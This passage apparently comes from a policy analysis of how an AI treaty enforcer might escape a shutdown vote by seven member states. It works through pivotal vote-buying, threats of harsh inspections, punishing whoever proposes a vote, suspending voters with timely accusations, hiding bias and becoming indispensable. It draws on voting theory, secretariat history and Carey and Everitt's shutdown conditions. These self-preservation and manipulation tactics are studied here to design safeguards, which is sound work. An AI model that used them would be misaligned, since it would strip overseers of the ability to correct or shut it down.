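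When the vote is on shutting down the briber itself, the 0.1 in the top row disappears, because an enforcer that has been switched off can't pay anyone. A member therefore gains nothing by refusing there. In Dal Bó's model, voters gain nothing by talking among themselves, because each is paid to break any informal agreement. Seven states that had all agreed to vote for shutdown would have no such reason to break their agreement. But it would last only as long as they trusted one another, because a delegate who suspected that two or more others would refuse would do better to refuse too.

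The trick fails if any one member can order shutdown, as the founders can with the kill switches in Forethought's plan. The enforcer then needs all seven members to refuse, and each refusal is pivotal. A member that refuses gives up a shutdown it could have ordered, so it will want the full 10 points in return. The enforcer must give 70 points in total, which equals the members' combined loss from its survival.

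### Why the price might be higher

The cheap version requires the enforcer to know how everyone voted. If it knows only the result, it can't tell which votes were pivotal. It can still promise a member 10 points if the enforcer stays on, but it has to promise and pay this to three members, for a total of 30. The total is also 30 if the enforcer can see the votes but can make only simple offers, such as "10 points if you refuse", because each of the three has to be better off refusing even when its own vote decides the result.

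A secret ballot would therefore make a large difference, provided the enforcer couldn't see how each government voted. Dal Bó points out that a briber with a spy could still see individual votes. An enforcer would be unusually well placed to do this, because its job is to find out what governments are hiding.

Simple offers may cost less than 30 if the enforcer makes them to more members than it needs. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* considers a committee of three in which two votes pass a proposal and a bribe of 1 is enough to win over any member. Bribing two members costs 2. But if the briber offers all three slightly more than 8/27 each, they are all certain to vote for the proposal in every equilibrium, and the total cost is about 0.89. Each member accepts less because they now have a smaller chance of casting the deciding vote.

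Dal Bó also assumes that members care only about the result, not about how they vote. But a government might lose support at home for protecting an unpopular enforcer. If that loss were worth 2 points, the enforcer would have to make up for it whether or not the vote was pivotal. It could do this most cheaply by paying four members 2 points each, plus the token, for a total of just over 8. Public anger therefore makes votes more expensive, but the enforcer still avoids paying for most of the harm. It might also avoid paying for the lost support if the public shared in the benefit. In Dal Bó's example, a government promises public projects to whole constituencies, whose voters then forgive their representative. Lighter inspections for a country's main chip manufacturer could have a similar effect.

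The members must also believe the enforcer's promises, but this is less of an obstacle than it sounds. If a member's refusal to switch the enforcer off decides the vote, the enforcer keeps running and can deliver what it promised. An enforcer that expects to face many votes also has a reason to build a reputation for keeping its word.

There is some indirect evidence that political influence can be cheap. Dal Bó cites an estimate that certain American interest groups receive benefits worth roughly 10,000 times what they spend on politics, and suggests that pivotal offers could help explain the gap. The estimate is consistent with the theory but doesn't show that anyone makes such offers. Many of those benefits might have gone to the same groups anyway.

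### When a rival is also bidding

So far this section has assumed that only the enforcer makes offers, but a state that wanted it shut down could make offers too. In *Buying Supermajorities* (1996), the political scientists Tim Groseclose and James Snyder analysed a contest in which one side bids for votes and the other then has a last chance to break up its coalition. They found that the side bidding first often does best to buy more votes than it needs.

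Suppose the enforcer bids first and a rival state will spend up to 60 points to get it shut down. Members now sell their votes to the higher bidder and care about how they vote, whatever the result. If the enforcer buys three refusals, the rival has to win back only one, so each must cost the rival 60 points. If the enforcer buys all seven, the rival has to win back five, so it is enough for each to cost the rival 12. The enforcer should also make all the members it buys equally expensive to win back, because the rival will target the cheapest.

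The table gives the enforcer's approximate cost, first when members don't mind how they vote and then when each would need 15 points just to offset a preference for voting to stop.

| Refusals bought | Refusals the rival must win back | Cost if members don't mind | Cost if members prefer to vote for shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 180 | 225 |
| 4 | 2 | 120 | 180 |
| 5 | 3 | 100 | 175 |
| 6 | 4 | 90 | 180 |
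| 7 | 5 | 84 | 189 |

Members with no preference are cheap to add, so the enforcer buys all seven. If members prefer shutdown, each extra one costs more, and the enforcer does best buying five. An enforcer that values continuing at 100 and shutdown at 0 would pay 84 but not 175. At a price of 175, it would give up without making an offer, and the rival would win without paying anyone. *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures* (Banks 2000) corrected one of Groseclose and Snyder's conditions for when the smallest possible coalition is cheapest, but these calculations don't depend on that condition.

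A rival can thus turn a nearly free vote into one that the enforcer can't afford. But this depends on the rival bidding last, and an enforcer that deals with every delegation daily might do so instead. Even if the rival bid first and bought all seven votes, the enforcer would need to win back only three. To prevent that, the rival would have to make each vote cost the enforcer at least a third of 100 points. If members didn't mind how they voted, this would take about 233 points, nearly four times what the rival is willing to spend.

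Fehrler and Schneider (2019), in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, tested the theory with 162 students. In most sessions, two bidders competed for the votes of seven computer-controlled legislators, four of whom made a majority. Bidders who went first and won ended up with an average of 4.8 to 6.6 votes, depending on the scenario, so they tended to buy more than they needed. Bidders also made costly mistakes. In the six scenarios where the theory predicted that the first bidder would always win, first bidders won 49 to 80 per cent of the time.

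When the students bid at the same time, the side that had previously gone first did better. In one scenario with turns, the second bidder was willing to spend so much that the first bidder had no profitable way to win and never did. With simultaneous bids, the former first bidder won 47.5 per cent of the time. An enforcer that made its offers in private would have some of this advantage, since its rival couldn't see which members it had approached.

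But competition doesn't always make votes expensive. Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky's *Vote Buying* (2004) found that if voters care only about the result, the party with the larger budget can win at negligible cost. In Groseclose and Snyder's model, by contrast, voters care about how they vote. Governments probably care about both the result and their own vote, so a rival would raise the enforcer's costs most when members had to defend their votes at home.

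### Payment in findings, warnings and inspections

An enforcer might have no money to offer, but it would control other things that governments value. It could classify a suspicious chip shipment as a bookkeeping error. It could warn a friendly government about a neighbour's secret programme a month before telling anyone else. Or it could send its most thorough inspectors to a member that had spoken against it. The 0.1-point token might be a polite sentence in an annual report, and the 10-point compensation might be a promise that the enforcer would close an investigation if the member's refusal decided the vote.

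Favours of this kind normally undermine the aims of an enforcer that cares about the treaty, because each ignored breach weakens the treaty. Pivotal offers largely avoid this problem. The enforcer could promise leniency to seven governments, win with seven refusals and never have to be lenient to any of them. It could corrupt a vote while still enforcing the treaty almost perfectly, and auditors checking its findings would see nothing unusual.

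Dal Bó's briber can only offer rewards, but an enforcer can also threaten. Suppose the enforcer warns a member that it will face strict inspections, and lose 12 points, if it votes for shutdown and the motion fails. The member would gain 10 points from shutdown and believes that its vote would raise the chance of shutdown from 40 to 60 per cent. Voting for shutdown therefore has an expected gain of 2 points, but also a 40 per cent chance of losing 12, which is an expected loss of 4.8, so the member refuses. If its vote would instead raise the chance from 75 to 95 per cent, the expected gain is still 2 points but the expected loss is only 0.6, so it votes for shutdown.

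The threat works best when members already expect the motion to fail, and their fear makes failure more likely. It wouldn't work if any one member could order shutdown, because a member that voted to stop the enforcer would always succeed, and the enforcer wouldn't be running to punish it. That rule therefore has another advantage besides the higher price of refusals, though it wouldn't stop an enforcer from punishing a member before the vote.

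Selective enforcement would be hard to prove. If an enforcer has forty credible leads but only enough staff for ten inspections, every inspection it chooses may be justified. Suppose eight of the ten fall on the three members that oppose it. If it had assigned each inspection to one of the seven members at random, this would happen about 2 per cent of the time. But members with something to hide are more likely both to oppose the enforcer and to attract its attention, so an honest enforcer could produce the same pattern. To tell the difference, members would have to examine the leads it had not pursued, and they would probably need the enforcer's own files.

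### Punishing the member that proposes a vote

Someone also has to put shutdown on the agenda. *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, 2004) explains how rulers who steal from almost everyone stay in power. Part of the explanation is that groups have to cooperate to remove a ruler. If one group proposes it, the ruler can tax that group heavily and give the proceeds to another group whose help the first one needs. The second group does better by taking the money. The first group expects this and stays quiet, so the ruler can go on stealing from both without ever having to carry out the punishment or pay the reward.

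An enforcer could do much the same with inspections. Suppose each inspection causes 2 points of disruption for the state that receives it. When a member proposes shutdown, the enforcer cancels five inspections in each of three undecided states and carries out all fifteen in the member that made the proposal. Each undecided state avoids 10 points of disruption, which fully compensates it for keeping the enforcer, while the proposer takes on 30 more. The enforcer has secured three refusals by shifting disruption to its opponent, without changing the total number of inspections or its budget.

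If members expect this, none of them will propose a shutdown vote, and the enforcer won't have to move any inspectors. To outsiders, years without a shutdown motion would look like trust in the enforcer, but they could also mean that each member is afraid to be the first to object.

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that weak institutions make divide-and-rule possible, and a treaty could have stronger institutions than a kleptocracy. It might fix the inspection schedule in advance, which would leave the enforcer little to redistribute. States can also protect themselves better than most citizens. A large power could respond to fifteen hostile inspections by refusing entry or leaving the treaty. A small state that relied on the enforcer to watch a dangerous neighbour would have fewer choices, so it would probably be the easiest to silence.

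### Suspending a voter

The enforcer might also be able to stop a member from voting. Suppose five of the seven members want to shut it down and two want to keep it, and the treaty automatically suspends the voting rights of any member accused of a breach. If the enforcer accuses one of the five shortly before the vote, four votes for shutdown remain.

Whether four votes are enough depends on how the treaty states its threshold. With seven members, "five votes" and "two-thirds of the members entitled to vote" mean the same thing, because two-thirds of seven is more than four. After a suspension, they no longer do:

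| Members suspended | Votes for and against shutdown | If five votes are required | If two-thirds of remaining members are required |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 to 2 | Passes | Passes |
| One | 4 to 2 | Fails | Passes |
| Two | 3 to 2 | Fails | Fails |

If the treaty always requires five votes, suspending a member that wants shutdown has the same effect as persuading it to refuse. With one member suspended, six can vote and blocking a shutdown takes 6 − 5 + 1 = 2 refusals, so the enforcer's two friends can protect it on their own. If three members are suspended, only four can vote, and an authorised shutdown is impossible even if all four want it.

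The two-thirds rule is harder to defeat. The motion passes if at least twice as many members vote for shutdown as against it. If five of seven members favor shutdown and the enforcer gets one of the five suspended, the motion still passes with four of the remaining six votes. If the enforcer gets two suspended, the motion fails because it has only three of the four votes it needs. The enforcer can also defeat the motion by winning over one of the five, which makes the vote four to three.

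A true accusation can also have this effect, and so can one that is soon dismissed. The enforcer could have a real but minor breach on file and report it the week before the vote. Even if an inquiry cleared the member a month later, the vote would be over. The other members couldn't simply ignore the accusation, because suspension exists partly to stop states that cheat from voting on the system that caught them.

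The problem is much smaller if the enforcer can only recommend a suspension and the other members must approve it. In this example, four of the other six members want the shutdown vote to go ahead, so they could reject an accusation that suited the enforcer. But they would be judging whether an ally had cheated while knowing that their decision would also settle the shutdown vote. A state that really had cheated might therefore keep its vote if it had four allies.

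### When members give one state control

Even without pressure from the enforcer, members might also concentrate the power to decide. *The Politics of Collective Principals* (Anesi and Buisseret, 2022) studies a collective principal, a group that must reach a joint decision before it can instruct its agent, in repeated negotiations with an agent. In one example, a customs union offers lower tariffs to an outside country in return for access to its market. The union's members don't know how much the other country needs to agree. A generous offer is certain to succeed, while a less generous one would concede less but might fail.

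At the start of every round, the members can change their own procedures, including who makes proposals, in what order, and which groups of members have enough votes to decide. They vote on these changes under the procedures already in force. Anesi and Buisseret prove that, in any equilibrium, the procedures eventually give one member control with probability one. That member either decides alone, which is formal control, or has a veto and always makes the first proposal, which is informal control. The other members still vote, but the controlling member always gets the offer it prefers.

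The proof depends on how members value information. In an example with five members deciding by simple majority, two have little to gain from a deal this round and prefer to gamble on a low offer. Two others have a lot to gain and want to make a generous offer. The fifth, which is in between, would support the generous offer if it controlled all future negotiations, but otherwise prefers the low one. The agent's response to a low offer would reveal something about how much it needs, and the members would then disagree less about later offers. That information protects a member that others may outvote in future, but is less useful to one with permanent control.

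The two members that want a deal therefore have a reason to give the fifth permanent control, since they get their deal now and don't worry much about later rounds. Together, the three have enough votes to do it. The other two might suggest a compromise, such as joint control by the two that want a deal. That can delay the outcome, but the members' interests keep changing, and at some point one of the two will be in the same position as the fifth member. The theorem holds even if the group starts with a unanimity rule, because giving up control can occasionally make every member better off.

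The result requires that members care enough about the near future and can amend their procedures in every round. Their gains from a deal must keep changing, and the agent's needs must change from time to time. Any two groups large enough to decide must share a member. A five-vote rule meets this condition, since any two groups of five among seven states share at least three members. The theorem doesn't apply if each state can order shutdown alone, because that rule fails the condition.

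Some of these conditions would fit a treaty poorly. Governments often need their parliaments' approval to amend a treaty, which takes years, and a state that joins one for its long-term security may not give up control for one good deal. The theorem also gives no estimate of how long the process takes. It is about offers to an agent, so it applies more naturally to regular negotiations over an enforcer's powers and resources than to a vote on shutting it down. It would matter for shutdown if the members could change the shutdown rule in those negotiations, or if the state that controlled the negotiations also came to control the shutdown vote.

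The enforcer would then have to win over only one government. With simple offers, the price would fall from 30 points to 10. But a state that decides alone always casts the pivotal vote, so token payments would no longer work. The enforcer would have to pay that state the full 10 points, whereas it could pay as little as 0.4 when seven states voted separately and it could see how each one voted. The other six states would still lose 60 points between them, and the enforcer would have no reason to compensate them.

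## What international secretariats have done to influence their member states

States have set up jointly run organisations since 1815, and most depend on their members for money, powers and leadership. The behaviour of their permanent staffs, known as secretariats, is the closest real evidence of how an enforcer might treat the states that vote on it. Some secretariats have sided with one group of members against another. Many have survived serious attempts to weaken them, though it is hard to tell how much their own efforts helped.

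### Room to act when members disagree

Political scientists often study these organisations through principal-agent theory, which asks how a principal can control an agent that acts on its behalf. *Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) defines delegation as a conditional grant of authority that the principal can take back, and agency slack as independent action by the agent that the principal doesn't want. The agent may make too little effort or shift policy towards its own preferences, as an enforcer would if it held back a report to protect itself.

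Hawkins and colleagues distinguish discretion, the freedom a principal chooses to give its agent, from autonomy, the freedom the agent still has under the principal's controls. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but little autonomy, because the United States and other members of the Security Council kept pressing them for specific results. A broad mandate therefore doesn't make an enforcer independent of its members, and an enforcer with a narrow mandate could have more autonomy if nobody watched it closely.

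Members can control a secretariat by writing detailed rules, screening candidates, demanding reports, setting up rival bodies and imposing sanctions. Hawkins and Jacoby, in *How agents matter* (2006), point out that scholars have paid much less attention to how agents get around these controls. Staff can do so when members disagree, because a divided group struggles to agree on a correction, or when staff have information that members lack. Martin (2006), in *Distribution, information, and delegation to international organizations*, treats both as possible sources of autonomy for the staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble.

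The voting rule affects how staff can use these openings. Cortell and Peterson, in *Synthesizing Rationalist and Constructivist Approaches to International Organizations*, argue that staff have the most freedom when they can act without prior approval and many members must agree to reverse them. If a few members hold control, staff are easier to stop but have fewer members to persuade. Suppose an enforcer starts rating each government's honesty, and five of its seven members must vote to end the practice. Three supporters are enough to keep it going, whereas the enforcer would have needed five if the same vote had been required to start.

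Heldt, Mello and colleagues (2022), in *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?*, compared sixteen UN institutions and found that slack went with staffing rules that favoured the institution, combined with either wide access to outside groups or both extensive authority and a vague mandate. Favourable staffing rules were close to a necessary condition for slack. For an AI enforcer, the nearest equivalent to these rules is probably control over who trains and updates it.

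Heldt and colleagues couldn't observe slack directly, so they inferred it from how members reacted, looking for cuts to budgets or staff, new monitoring committees and the hiring of outside evaluators. They acknowledge that members may cut a budget for other reasons and that some slack goes unpunished. The second problem is more serious for studying influence, because a secretariat that won its members over completely would face no cuts, and the researchers would count it as obedient.

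### Taking sides among members

In *Collusion in International Organizations* (2017), the political scientist Hylke Dijkstra argues that some states work informally with a like-minded secretariat at the expense of the others, whereas researchers often assume that states settle their differences before they deal with a secretariat. The colluding states gain the secretariat's expertise and its moral and legal authority, and the two sides can exchange resources. Dijkstra's examples are NATO's intervention in Libya in 2011 and the European Union's military operation in Chad in 2008. For a related paper, *The Role of the NATO Secretariat during the Libyan Intervention*, Dijkstra interviewed key decision-makers about the part played by NATO's roughly 1,250 international civil servants. Interviews can reveal cooperation that the minutes don't record, although people may misremember or exaggerate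 their own importance.

Collusion would be harder to detect than lobbying, because a member state might make the first approach. A government that wants its rival inspected could ask the enforcer for an analysis and present the findings as its own. Later, that government might defend the enforcer when members debate shutting it down. Neither would have to bribe the other, and both might believe they were protecting the treaty.

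Each member of the World Health Organization (WHO) has one vote in its assembly, and important questions require two-thirds of the votes cast. According to Cortell and Peterson, the African, Asian and Latin American states that received most of the WHO's technical help held a two-thirds majority after 1960. The staff proposed much larger budgets, and this majority approved them over the main donors' objections. In 1967, the director-general negotiated limits on budget growth with key states rather than risk losing the donors' support. The staff and the majority still won other disputes, including one over a 1981 code on marketing breast-milk substitutes, which the Reagan administration opposed.

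Staff could not make any of these changes without a majority, but they could choose which proposals to develop and give their allies expert arguments for them. They also had one form of influence that didn't depend on votes. The director-general can publish the reports of expert committees without members' approval, and no coalition of states can alter them.

The WHO's leadership has also lobbied members to protect the organisation itself. In 1989, the Palestine Liberation Organization applied to join, and the United States threatened to withhold its contribution, a quarter of the budget. Director-General Hiroshi Nakajima urged members to put the agency's health before politics and brokered a compromise. Many people would call this responsible leadership, but an AI enforcer that preferred to keep running would do the same if its most powerful member threatened it. An outsider might not be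 able to tell the two motives apart.

In 2011, the members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14. The United States stopped paying its contribution and later left. Heldt and colleagues present this as slack because, they say, the secretariat moved policy away from the wishes of its main principal. But a large majority of members had voted for the change, so it counts as slack only if the principal is the biggest contributor rather than the membership as a whole. An enforcer would face the same dispute whenever it sided with most of its members against a major power.

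Secretariat staff don't always try to expand their power when they can. *The Scope of IMF Conditionality* (Stone 2008) used the Fund's own records to test some critics' claim that the IMF is out of control and attaches as many conditions to its loans as borrowers will accept. It found that the Fund had held back from exploiting countries in a weak position. A later version found that American influence had reduced the conditions for some important countries, while the staff had broad authority over ordinary cases. An enforcer might likewise go easy on some states because a powerful member had asked it to, rather than to win their votes.

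### How FIFA's presidents looked after their voters

FIFA, the governing body of world football, has national associations as members rather than states, but they elect its president by a similar vote. Each of the more than 200 associations has one vote, so the smallest island counts as much as Brazil. In 1999, the year after Sepp Blatter won the presidency, FIFA launched a programme to build pitches, training centres and offices for its members and began paying every association $250,000 a year.

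Blatter won again in 2002 by 139 votes to 56, despite accusations of financial mismanagement from FIFA's general secretary. In May 2015, two days after Swiss police arrested several football officials in Zurich, he led his challenger by 133 votes to 73, and the challenger withdrew. Blatter announced his resignation four days later, as the corruption scandal grew. In the 2016 election to replace him, Gianni Infantino promised each association $5 million over four years and won with 115 of the 207 votes.

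Paying every association the same amount is a cheap way to win votes when their incomes differ widely. An extra $1.25 million a year would more than double the income of an association with $1 million, but would add only 1.25% to the income of one with $100 million. FIFA's ballot is secret, so a president can't reliably reward associations for how they voted. But if the payments depend on who wins, every association that wants them has a reason to support the candidate who promises them.

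The election results don't prove that the money decided them. The payments also built facilities in places that badly needed them, and associations may have voted for a president who served them well. An enforcer could offer poorer members free technical help, and it would be just as hard to tell whether that help had won their support. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the International Atomic Energy Agency already support peaceful chemistry and nuclear energy, which *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes as an incentive to take part. In a shutdown body of seven, three small states that wanted to keep such a programme could be enough to block a shutdown.

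### How members removed José Bustani

Members can also remove an executive quickly, as happened at the OPCW, which inspects chemical sites to verify that states are keeping the treaty banning chemical weapons. In 2000, its members unanimously reappointed its first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, for a term ending in 2005. Early in 2002, the United States, which paid 22 per cent of the budget, accused him of mismanagement and called for his removal. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the treaty, which would have allowed his inspectors into the country a year before the American invasion.

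In March, a motion against him failed in the Executive Council, a smaller body of 41 states. On 22 April, a special session of the full membership removed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

The 48 states that voted to remove Bustani made up about a third of the 145 members. The motion passed because the full session needed two-thirds of the votes cast for or against, and 48 of those 55 votes (87 per cent) were in favour. If abstentions had counted, the motion would have needed 66 of the 98 votes and would have failed. In the Council, where a decision takes two-thirds of all members, abstaining has the same effect as voting no. Abstaining appeals to governments that don't want to offend either side, so how a treaty counts abstentions can decide the result. If three of an enforcer's seven members vote for shutdown, one votes against and three abstain, the motion passes under the rule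 used to remove Bustani but fails under the Council's rule, which would require five votes.

Bustani refused to resign, defended himself before the members and lost the vote. His information and contacts didn't prevent his removal, and he had no way to stay in office after the vote. In 2003, the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization ruled that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him damages, but didn't give him his job back. The case also shows that pressure from one powerful member can lead others to remove an inspector who may have been doing the job properly.

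The vote was also about one person, and the OPCW carried on under a new director-general. Members might find it much harder to vote for a shutdown that would end inspections altogether.

The OPCW's investigators later concluded that Syria had used chemical weapons. Their findings led the member states to suspend Syria's right to vote in 2021, by 87 votes to 15.

### Which organisations die

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, found that more than a third of the international organisations created since 1815 had ceased to exist. Those with large and varied memberships tended to last longer. This fits the idea that disagreement among member states protects their agent, but organisations with many members may also last longer because more states find them useful.

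Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, asked whether the size of an international organisation's secretariat affects how likely the organisation is to survive. They studied 150 organisations between 1815 and 2014. They chose most at random within categories of region and subject, and added a few prominent ones, such as the UN and NATO. By 2014, 89 of them still existed, 36 had shut down, 16 had been replaced by successors and 9 had merged into other organisations.

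The statistical model estimates how each characteristic changes an organisation's risk of dying in a given year, if it has survived until then. Organisations with more than 50 permanent staff had a risk about 77 to 90 per cent lower than otherwise similar small ones, depending on the version of the model (coefficients of −1.46 to −2.32 on the log of the risk). Only four large organisations in the sample died: the League of Nations, the Rhineland Commission, the Soviet bloc's economic council and the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics.

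Wars between members, falling national incomes, and treaty clauses on withdrawal, amendment or expiry had no significant effect on an organisation's risk of death. The study coded expiry dates together with amendment procedures, so it doesn't show whether a strict renewal rule would make an enforcer easier to end. Organisations that used majority voting had a high risk of death in their early years, but after about ten years they became more likely to survive than those that decided by consensus. Of the 60 that allowed majority decisions, 12 died, at an average age of 15.

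The result for staff size has two weaknesses. Debre and Dijkstra found exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the other 50 had failed. They classed an organisation as small when the literature gave no sign of a sizeable staff. A failed organisation that left few records could therefore have been classed as small even if its staff was large, which would exaggerate the benefit of size. Powerful states may also give large staffs to the organisations they most want to keep. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge this possibility and say that the causal explanation needs more research.

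Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, widened the search to 534 organisations. They counted an organisation as major if it had a large membership, strong institutions or a substantial staff. Of the major organisations, 21 had died, or about 10 per cent, compared with 33 per cent of minor ones.

Members can also leave one at a time. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* studied withdrawals between 1815 and 2014 and found that one departure could leave an organisation's lifespan unchanged, while several made it more likely to die. When a region's dominant power left, the shock could prompt reforms that strengthened the organisation. If a state lost a vote to shut the enforcer down and left in protest, the enforcer might therefore survive and no longer face its strongest critic as a member.

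### Whether staff saved their organisations

Dijkstra and Debre describe four reasons why a major organisation might survive. Its members may find a new use for its expertise and equipment after the original problem has gone, or they may tolerate poor work because a replacement would be costly and uncertain. Its staff may persuade members to give them new tasks, or may defend the organisation against its critics. An enforcer could survive for any of these reasons, but only the staff's efforts resemble an attempt to influence voters.

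Secretariats often lobby for organisations that their members already have reasons to support. NATO lost its original purpose when the Cold War ended, but its command structure remained useful for other operations. NATO officials worked with the United States to expand the alliance's role, and their efforts may have succeeded because the members already had a reason to agree. When the United States stopped funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, the agency campaigned for other governments to give more. The campaign is good evidence that staff fight for their organisation, but weaker evidence that lobbying alone can save one, because those governments may have valued the agency's schools and clinics anyway.

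The failures are more informative, because they show that a large staff can't always save an organisation its members no longer want. The League of Nations had a large staff, but after the Second World War its members thought a new organisation was worth the cost of replacing it. The International Refugee Organization had valuable expertise and equipment, but its members treated these as sunk costs once they thought its task was largely over. Dijkstra and Debre conclude that officials in both organisations lacked the ability to respond effectively.

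Dijkstra and Debre cite research by Julia Gray, who found that only half of international economic organisations were functioning. The rest had either died or become "zombies" that kept operating without making progress on their mandates. An organisation can therefore survive without being useful, perhaps because governments don't bother to close something cheap that causes them no trouble.

Staff numbers can't distinguish between these explanations, because a larger staff can do more useful work as well as more lobbying. A better study would compare equally useful organisations whose staff put different amounts of effort into defending them. Without that comparison, the record is fairly strong evidence that large organisations rarely die, but much weaker evidence that their staff are the cause.

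### How far an AI enforcer would resemble a secretariat

An AI enforcer might influence its members more effectively than any secretariat has. It could negotiate with every delegation at once and remember each conversation. It would also know more than the delegations did, and this advantage could be much greater than the one secretariat officials can gain. Dijkstra's study of UN peacekeeping, *Shadow bureaucracies and the unilateral control of international secretariats*, describes how officials who prepare decisions can gather more information than member states have, then use it to suggest options close to their own interests.

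Losing a vote might not stop an AI enforcer that controlled weapons or essential computer systems. Bustani had no comparable power. Members have also restrained secretariats, including the WHO's, by threatening to withhold money. That threat would be weaker against an enforcer that already had the computers and electricity it needed.

Human staff also have different loyalties, so an official who is asked to hide a finding may refuse, leak it or warn a government. An enforcer made up of many copies of one system might have no such dissenters, and a fault in its training could affect every copy at once.

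In other ways, the comparison exaggerates the danger, because officials have salaries, pensions and careers to protect, while an AI system needn't have any equivalent. But personal gain is only one of the officials' motives. Cortell and Peterson argue that professional staff also think of survival in terms of advancing the organisation's mandate. WHO doctors may defend their agency because they care about public health, and an enforcer trained to care about a treaty could protect itself for the same kind of reason.

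States can also examine an AI system in ways that they couldn't examine officials such as Bustani or Blatter. They could keep a record of every message it sends and check whether it gives friendly and hostile members the same advice. Before appointing it, they could run copies of it through simulated votes on its future. But the enforcer might recognise the tests, and engineers can't yet reliably predict a system's behaviour from its internal workings.

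## When dependence on the enforcer makes shutdown too costly

An enforcer can survive a shutdown vote without persuading or paying anyone if enough members depend on it too heavily to give it up. Similarly, some secretariats have lasted because their members expected replacing them to be costly and uncertain. An AI enforcer could become indispensable in this way even if it told its members the truth and was ready to stop on command.

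### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* sets out what has to be true for a shutdown request to protect people. The model, which came up briefly earlier, is a chain of five steps:

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

D₁ and D₂ are the AI system's decisions before and after the human's request, H. S is whether the system shuts down, and U is the human's utility. Each step can affect the next. H is 0 when the human requests shutdown, and S is 0 when the system shuts down. The model separates D₂ from S because a system can decide to shut down and still fail to, for instance if its first decision created helper programs that keep running without it.

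The paper's example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. Its first decision, D₁, is how to steer the conversation, which may discourage the user from leaving. Its second is whether to stop when the user asks or open a new window and continue. For an enforcer, D₁ covers all its work before the vote, including what it inspects and which data it shares.

Carey and Everitt define three conditions, in which U₀ is the utility the human would get if the system shut down:

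- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1
- Vigilance: if E[U | what the human knows] < E[U₀ | what the human knows], then H = 0
- Caution: E[U₀] ≥ 0

The "do" in the first formula means that someone imposes the request from outside, so the system must stop even when nobody would normally have asked it to. A vigilant human requests shutdown whenever the available information suggests that stopping is better than continuing, and may also request it at other times. Caution means that shutdown would leave the human, on average, at or above zero, the neutral level. For a treaty, a natural choice of zero is the members' position before they appointed the enforcer.

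The three conditions together guarantee that the human's expected utility is at least zero. To prove this, Carey and Everitt divide the situations that the human can tell apart into those where shutdown is better and those where it isn't. Where shutdown is better, a vigilant human requests it and an obedient system stops, so the human gets the value of shutdown. In every other situation, continuing is worth at least as much as shutdown, so the human gets at least that value. The human's expected utility is therefore at least the expected value of shutdown, which the caution condition requires to be zero or more.

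Suppose an enforcer works well 80 per cent of the time and is biased 20 per cent of the time, with these values for its overseer:

| Situation | Probability | Value if it continues | Value if it shuts down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works well | 80% | 10 | 2 |
| Biased | 20% | −50 | −5 |

Always shutting the enforcer down would be worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.6, so the enforcer is cautious. A vigilant overseer shuts it down only when it is biased and gets 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7. An overseer who couldn't tell whether the enforcer was biased would have to compare the averages of −2 for continuing and 0.6 for shutdown. That overseer would always shut it down and lose most of the benefit of having an enforcer.

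### Why an obedient system can still be impossible to stop

Suppose members rely on the enforcer so heavily that shutting it down when it is biased is worth −60 instead of −5. A vigilant overseer would then leave a biased enforcer on, because that is worth −50. The average result is −2, even though the enforcer has never disobeyed and the overseer has made no mistake. Carey and Everitt added a further condition, caution, to rule out such cases. The enforcer fails it because always shutting it down would be worth −10.4.

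Some other tests of human control miss this problem. Alexander Turner proposed non-obstruction, which requires a system to leave people at least as well off as shutting it down would, even if they changed their minds about what they wanted. Carey and Everitt prove that a system meets this requirement exactly when it is obedient and keeps its overseer vigilant, as long as the change of mind doesn't make the overseer less vigilant. Non-obstruction doesn't require caution, so an enforcer can pass the test even if it has become indispensable.

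The indifference methods described earlier don't solve the problem either, because the proofs that they work assume caution. Even an enforcer that didn't care about the vote could become indispensable by doing its job in the most centralised way.

Caution is an average across situations, so an enforcer can count as cautious even if shutting it down would do its members too much harm when it is biased, which is the only time they would want to stop it. If continuing were worth 18 in the good situation and shutdown 16, always shutting the enforcer down would be worth 0.8 × 16 − 0.2 × 60 = 0.8. The enforcer would then count as cautious, even though shutdown when it was biased would still be worth −60. States would do better to require caution in each serious situation they can foresee.

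Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm that makes a system do its task as well as it can while meeting all three conditions. They acknowledge that the algorithm needs an accurate measure of what the human values, and that anyone with such a measure could just tell the system to maximise it. As a rough substitute for caution, they suggest penalising actions that have large or irreversible effects. An enforcer could lose points for anything that left member states less able to manage without it, but somebody would have to measure that ability.

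### The manipulation that the conditions allow

Carey and Everitt argue that a cautious system that keeps its overseer vigilant can't avoid shutdown by threatening or deceiving the overseer or withholding information. It can still manipulate the overseer about other things, as long as the overseer is still better off keeping it on. Their example is a system that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. An enforcer that provides 30 points of security could likewise manipulate its members into granting it powers that leave them 20 points worse off. They would still be 10 points better off with the enforcer, so a vigilant shutdown body wouldn't need to stop it. The more useful an enforcer is, the more manipulation of this kind the definition allows.

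The claim about withheld information also needs qualifying, because vigilance depends only on what the overseer knows. Suppose the enforcer in the first table is biased 10 per cent of the time instead of 20, and hides its bias. For an overseer who can't tell whether the enforcer is biased, continuing is worth 4 on average and shutdown 1.3, so a vigilant overseer keeps it running. All three conditions hold and the average result is good, but a biased enforcer has avoided shutdown by hiding its bias. To prevent this, states would need a separate duty to disclose.

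### Seven states with unequal costs

With one overseer, a system has to be indispensable to that overseer. With a vote, it needs to be indispensable only to a blocking coalition, a group of members whose refusal is enough to prevent shutdown. Suppose an enforcer has become biased and five of seven votes would shut it down:

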